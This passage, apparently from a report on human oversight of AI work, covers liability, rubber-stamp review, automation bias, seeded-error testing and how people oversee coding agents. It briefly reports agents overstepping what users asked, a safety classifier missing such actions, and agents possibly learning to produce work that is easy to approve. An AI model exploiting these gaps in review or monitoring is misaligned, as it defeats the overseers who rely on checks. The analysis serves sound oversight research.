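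A firm can also make checking faster or easier, as Cachon recommends in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. Cachon also argues that people should learn which tasks an AI system handles badly. If the clinician knew that most wrong denials involved old scans, $p$ would be much higher for those files, and checking them would be worth the effort.

Incentives can't help people who have lost the skill to check. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a workforce that learns mainly from handling the AI's failures and forgets when it leaves cases to the AI. In this model, the better the AI is, the more cases people must work through themselves to stay competent. The estimated share for radiologists is more than nine in ten cases, which would cancel most of the time the AI saves. The share would be lower if people also learned by checking answers that turned out to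 be right.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person who operates an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it. The term *moral crumple zone* comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the operator protects the system.

One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and the stall warning stopped at the steepest angles and restarted when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that the sensors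 could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes, but American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. US aviation rules likewise make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

The pilots did make a fatal mistake, which Elish doesn't deny, but she objects that blaming the nearest person hides the choices of designers, managers and regulators. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off in self-driving mode. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

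Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators and the press blamed its software. Elish suggests this was partly because the technicians could not have seen the fault, and partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Her paper is about public blame rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents cannot show how often operators are blamed.

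The insurance clinician could easily end up in this position. The clinician has no time to check 340 of the denials made each day, but a patient harmed by one of them will still find the clinician's signature on it. The supervisor in *Hill* is a poor example of a crumple zone because he ran the firm and could have read the letter.

Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. Keeping a named signatory also gives an injured patient someone to sue. Without one, there may be nobody left to sue if the developer's contract disclaims responsibility. A clinician whose licence is at risk with every signature also has a reason to refuse 400 files a day.

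The need to compensate the patient is a fairly weak argument for personal liability when a solvent employer can pay instead, although the patient might have to prove that the employer was careless, because an AI agent is not an employee. The argument about refusing is better, but it assumes that the overseer can realistically refuse. A partner can decline to sign a brief, while a junior reviewer who turns away 340 files may lose the job to someone less scrupulous. Personal liability is much easier to justify for people who can limit their own workload or stop the system.

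### Dividing liability for AI work

In most US states, health care providers are liable if a patient is harmed while the provider is using an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, in Tanner (2026), *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*. He describes a "standoff" between hospitals and AI developers over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them.

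Developers have used their contracts to leave responsibility with doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. An overseer's sign-off can therefore protect the developer even if the overseer had no practical way to check the software's result.

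In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, it also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors if they require doctors to use a particular product. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's framework targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which shift the cost of a claim from one party to another.

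The AMA reasons much as Elish does. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports its argument that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control. The AMA also has an obvious interest in the outcome, and its own news service has called the doctor "captain of the AI ship", a title that once meant liability for everyone's mistakes. The protection would depend heavily on what "as intended" means. If a product's instructions require the physician to verify every result, a physician who skips the check might lose the protection, however little time there was to do it.

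Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill would do nearly the opposite. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would make developers immune from civil liability for AI errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish documents describing the model and how they want it to behave. The bill would override state liability rules, according to PYMNTS. These documents could help a professional decide which outputs to distrust, but the insurance clinician would still not have time to read 340 more files.

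Other measures would make developers pay more often:

- Under the CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, third parties could bring lawsuits against AI developers more easily, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
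- Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.
- A European Union directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. A developer can then be liable for injuries that a defect causes without having been careless.

A German court also rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves" when it held Google liable in June 2026 for errors in its AI search summaries (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The ruling may not help a professional who signed off on an AI's work, though, because search users never promised to check the summaries.

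US law has not settled who is liable for most harm that AI agents might cause. Eastland (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but few precedents establish whether the developer or the user should pay. Utah has been considering shared liability, and Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has taken out malpractice insurance, according to Tanner.

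Economic theory offers one test for these proposals. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that making the operators of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. Making the clinician liable for all 400 denials fails this test if the clinician already checks as many as time allows. The insurer could respond to liability by hiring more reviewers or slowing the system down, and the developer by making it more accurate.

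## Why do reviewers approve without reading?

Some reviewers have the time and authority to check a file, yet approve it within seconds. Utah has unusually detailed records of this for search warrants. A police officer who wants to search a home or a phone submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts. A judge then decides whether it shows *probable cause* (roughly, good reason to expect evidence of a crime). Utah's electronic system logs, to the second, when the judge opens the affidavit and when they decide.

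*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), the largest study of warrants so far, used these logs to time the review of about 33,500 applications between March 2017 and January 2020. The 119 judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, not counting those that officers withdrew. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. These times include any editing of the warrant, so the judges spent even less time reading. Electronic filing is probably not the main reason for the speed, because a 1985 study that observed 84 warrant proceedings found a median of two minutes and 12 seconds.

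### How much could the judges have read?

De Figueiredo and colleagues compared the word count of each approved affidavit with its review time. Judges probably read legal documents faster than the usual 240 or so words a minute, so the researchers assumed speeds of 350 to 650. Even at 650 words a minute, a substantial share of approvals came too soon for the judge to have read the whole affidavit.

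The correlation between warrant length and review time was 0.069, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly. It was 0.066 when length included only the words that stated facts, not standard phrases or the officer's qualifications. Drink-driving warrants, which are short and formulaic, did not explain the speed either, since excluding them raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds.

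The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A judge who opens an affidavit and then goes to lunch leaves a record of an hour-long review, and a few such records can hide a real link between length and time. The researchers removed only the 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours. Their own medians for different types of crime suggest that judges did spend longer on longer documents:

| Type of crime | Median length | Median time to approve | Implied speed |
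|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 words | 1 min 58 s | 335 words a minute |
| Property | 1,149 words | 3 min 22 s | 341 words a minute |
| Violent | 1,190 words | 3 min 17 s | 362 words a minute |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 words | 3 min 49 s | 371 words a minute |

These speeds are rough, because the affidavit of median length did not necessarily take the median time. They are fast but possible, especially for someone who knows which paragraphs to skip. The typical judge may well have skimmed most of the typical affidavit.

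The quickest approvals are much harder to defend. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid in which police could enter without announcing themselves. The affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it in that time. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant that authorized the seizure of a rose gold iPhone but did not say whose it was.

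De Figueiredo and colleagues concede that they do not know how long a proper review takes or what share of applications deserves approval. Most applications may be sound, because officers learn what judges will accept. They read 231 randomly chosen files that judges had approved and found several with very thin support. However, they had expected most approvals to be justified, and they did not estimate an error rate.

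### What an approval rate can't show

A high approval rate proves nothing by itself. If 2% of items are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them and a sleeping reviewer approves 100%. A reviewer who rejects one item in fifty at random also approves 98%, while letting nearly every bad item through. With $p$ and $s$ again standing for the share of bad items and the catch rate, let $f$ be the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The approval rate is then

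$$A = 1 - ps - (1-p)f.$$

Even someone who knows $p$ cannot work out both $s$ and $f$ from $A$.

| Reviewer, if 2% of items are bad | Bad items caught | Sound items rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Careful but fallible | 80% | 0% | 98.4% |
| Careful but too strict | 80% | 5% | 93.5% |
| Rejects one in fifty at random | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| Asleep | 0% | 0% | 100% |

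Comparing reviewers with each other is more informative. Some Utah judges approved nearly every application, while colleagues in the same district approved fewer than 80%. Judges take turns on duty, so they should receive a similar mix of applications, and differences this large suggest they applied different standards. But the mix may differ somewhat, because some officers said they waited for a more favourable judge to come on duty before applying. The comparison also doesn't show which judges were right.

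Review times help if an organisation compares them with the length and difficulty of each file. The Utah judges took a median of nearly seven minutes to deny an application and under three to approve one. In principle a denial could be quicker, since the judge can stop at the first missing element. The researchers think judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. This is efficient when most applications are sound, but it catches only faults that show up on a quick read.

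Written reasons are good evidence of a review when they mention something the reviewer could have learned only from the file. A clinician can write "reviewed and agree" without opening anything, but has to open last year's scan to describe what it shows. Many of the Utah warrants repeated the officer's wording, and this is apparently how the unidentified iPhone got through. Written reasons are weaker evidence if the reviewer can ask an AI tool to write them.

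Seeded errors measure the catch rate directly, and airports already use them. Security software adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and, if the screener spots it, immediately reveals that it was a test. US screeners whose monthly score falls too low must take remedial training, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Even a few seeded errors can expose a reviewer who is not reading. If an insurer planted ten false denials, a clinician who catches 80% of errors would miss all ten about once in ten million tries.

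An organisation could also have someone re-examine a random selection of past decisions. De Figueiredo and colleagues recommend occasional audits of this kind for judges, according to a review in Jotwell.

### Does attention fade?

The oldest explanation for poor checking is that people can't stay alert for long. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Many laboratory studies have since found a similar decline, which is why some regulations require baggage screeners to take a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

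Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, looked for the same decline in attention during real work. They used records from a trial in England in which 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women. The experts did not find fewer cancers late in a session, even after reading 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which takes about two hours at the median pace.

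The experts also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and called back fewer healthy women for tests. In one arm of the trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern, so it was not just a result of easier cases coming last. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating shorter reviews with a steady approval rate as a sign of waning attention. An employer using that sign here would have worried about these experts without good reason.

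Mackworth's observers missed the signal if they looked away, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the expert decides. The experts could also rest when they liked, so the result may not hold for people with a quota. The insurance clinician's files can wait too, so fading attention is less likely to be a problem if the clinician can take breaks. Someone watching an AI agent act in real time, however, is in much the same position as Mackworth's observers.

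### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Only about 0.3% of screening mammograms show cancer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that cancers still made up about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the known cancers.

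Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, half of them from patients with cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic, so those seven were not too faint to see.

The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference. But people would presumably take more care with real patients. Laboratory studies also find the effect when they change only how often the target appears. In the first such study, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the target appeared in 1% of images instead of half, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one.

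If the same is true of reading documents, people will catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as the system improves. Suppose the error rate of the insurer's AI falls from 2% to 0.2% and, as a result, reviewers catch 50% of its errors instead of 80%. Reviewers who check all 400 files would then miss 0.4 errors a day instead of 1.6, so patients would still be better off. But the reviewers would catch only 0.4 errors a day, down from 6.4, for the same 40 hours of work.

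### Trusting the machine too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

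Physicians who received flawed AI advice scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases where the advice was wrong, the gap on those cases was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that around 70% of the physicians used the advice, although it was optional.

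Experience offers some protection against accepting wrong suggestions. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

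Neither experiment involved real patients, so the participants may have been less careful than usual. But the advice was wrong far more often than a good system's would be, which gave them more chances to learn not to trust it.

### Dismissing too many alerts

Prescribing software produces the opposite mistake. Doctors often dismiss its warnings about allergies and drug interactions. Ancker and colleagues (2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to drug alerts and to reminders about recommended care. With each additional reminder during a visit, the clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Seeing more patients made no clear difference, and their response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

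This was not a randomised experiment, and patients who trigger many reminders may also have more urgent problems. Still, the results suggest that the clinicians were coping with too many uninformative messages, rather than simply getting tired or used to them. Ignoring such messages can be reasonable, and obeying them can do harm when they are wrong. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which erroneous alerts increased prescribing errors overall.

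An AI agent that asks permission for every harmless step is likely to lead its overseer to approve requests without reading them. The overseer learns that the answer is nearly always yes, and may say yes again when the agent asks to delete the wrong folder. Removing the pointless requests would probably help more than telling the overseer to concentrate.

### Do training, pay or explanations help?

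The evidence that training helps is weak. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and the planted errors still misled them. But the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect without removing it.

Rewards can help people find rare targets, at least in the laboratory. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when rarer targets carried higher rewards, frequency had a stronger effect than reward. A bonus for finding rare errors may therefore only partly make up for their rarity.

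Explanations have a poor record of preventing automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised study in which a systematically biased AI model made clinicians less accurate, and explanations of its output did not fully restore their accuracy. Explanations can even increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

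Forcing people to slow down has not solved the problem of rare targets either. Becker and colleagues list several failed remedies, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not looked at. This is another reason to doubt that a minimum review time would help much.

Their experiments support using seeded errors. They asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls, when only 10% of the displays contained one. In some sessions they added displays, many or all of them with a T, and showed the students the answer afterwards. The students then found more of the other Ts without raising more false alarms. A later experiment suggested that this worked because Ts seemed more common, not just because of the feedback.

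When students searched for both T and O, they improved mainly on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. Planting denials with the wrong patient's name might therefore do little to help a clinician notice an ignored scan.

Seeding on this scale would also use up nearly a quarter of the clinician's reviewing time. When every extra display contained a T, the extras raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% from a real error rate of 2%, an insurer would have to plant errors in about 14 of the 60 files the clinician checks each day. A few seeded errors are enough to expose a reviewer who reads nothing, but may be too few to make reviewers more alert.

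It is also uncertain how well seeding errors works outside the laboratory. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each mammogram. An organisation that can afford a second reader may gain little from seeded errors except a way to measure how well both readers are doing.

### Losing the skill to check

These experiments mostly last hours or days, whereas an overseer may review an AI system's work for years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can leave people unable to do the part of the job that remains. Designers automate what they can and expect a human operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skills and a current understanding of what the system is doing. People maintain both by doing the job, which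 the machine now does, so operators of more reliable machines are less prepared to take over. The failures left to the operator also tend to be unusual ones that need more skill than routine work.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated system can rely on skills they learned by doing the work manually, but their successors may never acquire those skills. For example, a lawyer who drafted contracts for twenty years may be better at reviewing an AI's drafts than someone who has only ever reviewed them and so may not know what a good contract leaves out.

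Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that reviewing an agent's work gradually destroys the ability to review it. They also suggest a feedback loop in which tired people approve work too easily, developers train agents on those approvals, and the agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, which reports no new experiment. Some of the studies it cites concern people who use AI to do a task, not people who review its work. One found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that they had become worse at judging essays. The paper also cites experienced programmers who assume that an agent's code is correct if it passes its tests. This shortcut is risky, but it does not show that they used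 to check more carefully. The paper presents the feedback loop as a possibility.

A direct test would track the share of errors reviewers catch over many months and compare it with the share caught by similar people who still do the work themselves. The result could depend on how they review. Radiologists who examine the whole image before they see the AI's opinion get much more practice than those who only confirm its findings.

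Bainbridge's argument is still plausible enough to justify some precautions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI and, in other cases, record their own view before they see the agent's. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes a similar proposal and compares it to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot.

If the clinician decided six files a day without seeing the AI's answer, and each took ten minutes instead of six, they could still get through 56 files a day instead of 60. Comparing those six decisions with the AI's would also give the insurer a steady, independent measure of how often the two disagree. But nobody knows whether six files would be enough, and *The Institutional Window* estimates a far larger share for radiologists.

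## How much of AI agents' work do people check now?

Most measurements of how people oversee AI agents come from programming, where agents already do much of the work and the tools record every approval. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. People can check an agent while it works, by approving its commands, or afterwards, by reviewing the finished code. In the largest experiment so far, people caught about one dangerous command in seven. At a company that doubled its output with AI, the share of finished changes that no person reviewed roughly tripled.

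### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user to approve most commands before it ran them. These requests are called *permission prompts*. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team subscribers to "auto mode", in which a classifier, an AI system that judges whether an action is risky, decides instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence behind the change.

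Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of a routine permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Each tester was therefore shown one seeded error, and coverage was complete because everyone had to answer the prompt.

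The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too, so a person who checks only what this classifier allows would probably catch less than 13.6%.

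The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In everyday use, people reject 3% of all permission prompts, most of which are harmless. The two groups are different people, but the similar rates suggest that late in a session, the content of a prompt made little difference to whether the testers approved it.

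These figures warrant caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people let it run for longer. Anthropic also built the classifier to block dangerous commands and commissioned the test, so it had a strong influence on the score. Less obvious cases are harder for the classifier to catch. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier of the time let 17% of them through. In that post, Anthropic acknowledges that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

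The testers may also have been less careful than people at work. They were using an environment built for the study, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, and some may have noticed the danger and approved it anyway. This could explain why the catch rate was low, but it is a weaker explanation for why the rate fell, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start of the session. The rate may have fallen partly because testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, and they may have been less careful from the beginning.

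Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

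### Why people reject plans but approve commands

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they check, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks, so they are willing to refuse it.

A plan is easier to judge than a permission prompt because it describes the whole task, it comes before the agent has done much work, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. A permission prompt shows one command in the middle of the job. The user may have to work out what the command does, which files it affects and why the agent needs it, and then do the same for another prompt a minute later.

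The contrast suggests asking people for judgement at a few points where they know something the agent doesn't, such as what the task is for, and leaving most routine commands to automatic checks. But the 39% measures how often people rejected plans, which doesn't show how often they catch dangerous steps. Someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention a requirement. To learn whether people notice dangerous steps, Anthropic would have to insert some into plans deliberately and record how often people catch them.

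Many users have already reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% have a rule that allows any command, and another 43% have rules that amount to much the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. If dangerous commands are equally common in every session, and users who see a prompt catch the same share as the testers did, prompts would stop only about 10% of dangerous commands (75% of 13.6%), and fewer once these rules are included.

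Some people who have stopped approving each step still check the actions that could do the most damage. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at three of Anthropic's customers work. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, often has three or four sessions running in auto mode at once. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, at the technology company Gusto, verifies every step by hand when the agent works on live systems. Evan Magnussen, at the health company Garner, does not let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

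These accounts come from a promotional article, so they can't show how common such habits are. The choices are still sensible, because a developer can usually undo a bad edit to a file on their own computer but can't undo an email that a customer has already read.

### Twice as much code for each reviewer

When the agent finishes, the developer normally submits the result as a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it is added to the shared code. This review is much more like a partner's review of a brief than a permission prompt is.

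In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a target of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests (those added to the shared code) per engineer. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

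The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The company had AI tools review most of the extra work. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers left a written comment on 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end. They approved about half without comment throughout.

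These percentages give an incomplete picture of what reviewers did because the total number of pull requests grew so much. The table applies them to 100 pull requests before the increase and the corresponding 310 after it.

| What human reviewers did | Before (of 100) | April 2026 (of 310) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

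Human reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

The approvals without comments more likely reflect a shortage of time than cleaner AI code, though a reviewer can also read code carefully and have nothing to say. He and colleagues found that after the target was set, AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. If AI had started writing cleaner code, reviewers might have commented on it less.

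Careful review did not get faster either. Before the surge, 90% of the pull requests that received a commented human review were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit (the first saved piece of code). That time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times improved in 2026 only because more pull requests skipped this kind of review.

### What a steady revert rate can show

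A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier change caused a problem. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, whereas they should have become more common if reviewers had been letting many more serious faults through. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes by the same author in the same part of the company's code. Within a week of an AI-authored change, a fix was 5.3 percentage points more likely than after other changes, but a new feature was also 4.8 points more likely. This suggests that developers did more work of both kinds after AI-authored changes, with no noticeable shift towards repairs.

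This is fair evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. The automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or human review may never have prevented many reverts.

It is much weaker evidence that the drop in human review did no harm. Suppose that 5% of changes contain a fault bad enough to revert, and that a human reviewer catches 30% of those faults. When human review falls from 89% of changes to 68%, the share of changes that go through with such a fault rises only from 3.7% to 4.0%. A slight improvement in the code would hide that increase.

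Reverts also depend on someone noticing the fault, and fewer people were reading the code. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and badly organised code may work well for months before anyone has to modify it. Developers who do notice a fault may fix it instead of reverting the whole change. In estimates by He and colleagues, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

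Although the revert rate held steady, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level because there were so many more changes. This matters because users are affected by the total number of faults, whatever percentage of changes contain one.

This was one company with generous AI budgets, and its developers chose when to start using the tools. But other projects also show signs of strain. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the open-source pull requests people produced with AI were closed without an explicit review. Bodkin and colleagues found that code output increased in leading open-source AI projects while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

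Some AI researchers read even less of what agents produce for them. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI research work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. These audits could expose people who approved work they didn't understand, which counting approvals or reverts can't do.

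### What people do when they can't read everything

Approval records show how often people review an agent's work, but not what they look at. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), Dhanorkar interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. They did much of this oversight before the agent started, by setting limits on what it could do, agreeing a plan with it and dividing large tasks into pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched it work, beyond an occasional glance.

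A few developers still reviewed finished code in full. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Others described four shortcuts, each of which can fail in a different way.

| Shortcut | When it can fail |
|---|---|
| Checking the plan instead of the code | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests do not cover the fault |
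| Skimming the output, the agent's explanation or a summary | The fault is in a detail |
| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory | The reviewer would not recognise the fault |

The first shortcut makes the high rejection rate for plans less reassuring. Someone may study a plan closely and then assume the agent followed it, but one developer complained that the agent sometimes goes off "on a tangent". The fruit-fly analysis is an example of the second problem. The agent used one fly to stand in for the whole group, and the results passed the numerical check because that fly happened to be close to average.

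Someone who reads all of an agent's work may still miss faults. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but a newcomer to the language might easily miss a fault that an experienced Go programmer would see. Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and trusted the result more when the agents agreed. This helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

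Corrections add to review time. An agent asked to fix one fault may change other parts of the code too, so some developers felt they had to review everything again. If a change takes ten minutes to read and needs two rounds of correction, reading all of it each time takes half an hour, so an estimate based on a single reading would be far too low.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The developers adjusted their effort to the stakes, and some were stricter with code that had to fit into an existing product than with prototypes. But the interviews can't show how well any of the shortcuts works, because nobody counted the errors the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers also mostly gave their agents small tasks, and glancing at the results is much riskier when an agent has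 been working all night.

The computational biology team that Passi and Singh observed had a more deliberate way to check work without reading all of it. In one task, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). Ryo, the team's lead researcher, checked a graph of the positions of the fly's two front legs over two seconds. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they do not, something has already gone wrong with the data, and there is no point in examining the labels.

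Ryo could then look at a graph of the leg's speed with a line marking the cut-off between stance and swing. Shading showed when the fly was walking, because the stance and swing labels mean nothing while it is standing still or grooming. Because he knew what a walking fly should look like, he could use these graphs to check several steps of the analysis in much less time than reading the agent's code would take.

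They could still miss a serious error. For example, the programming language Python numbers list items from zero, while MATLAB, another language common in science, numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between the two without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code runs without an error message, and the graphs still look plausible. To find the mistake, someone would have to think of it in advance and check some labels against the video frames.

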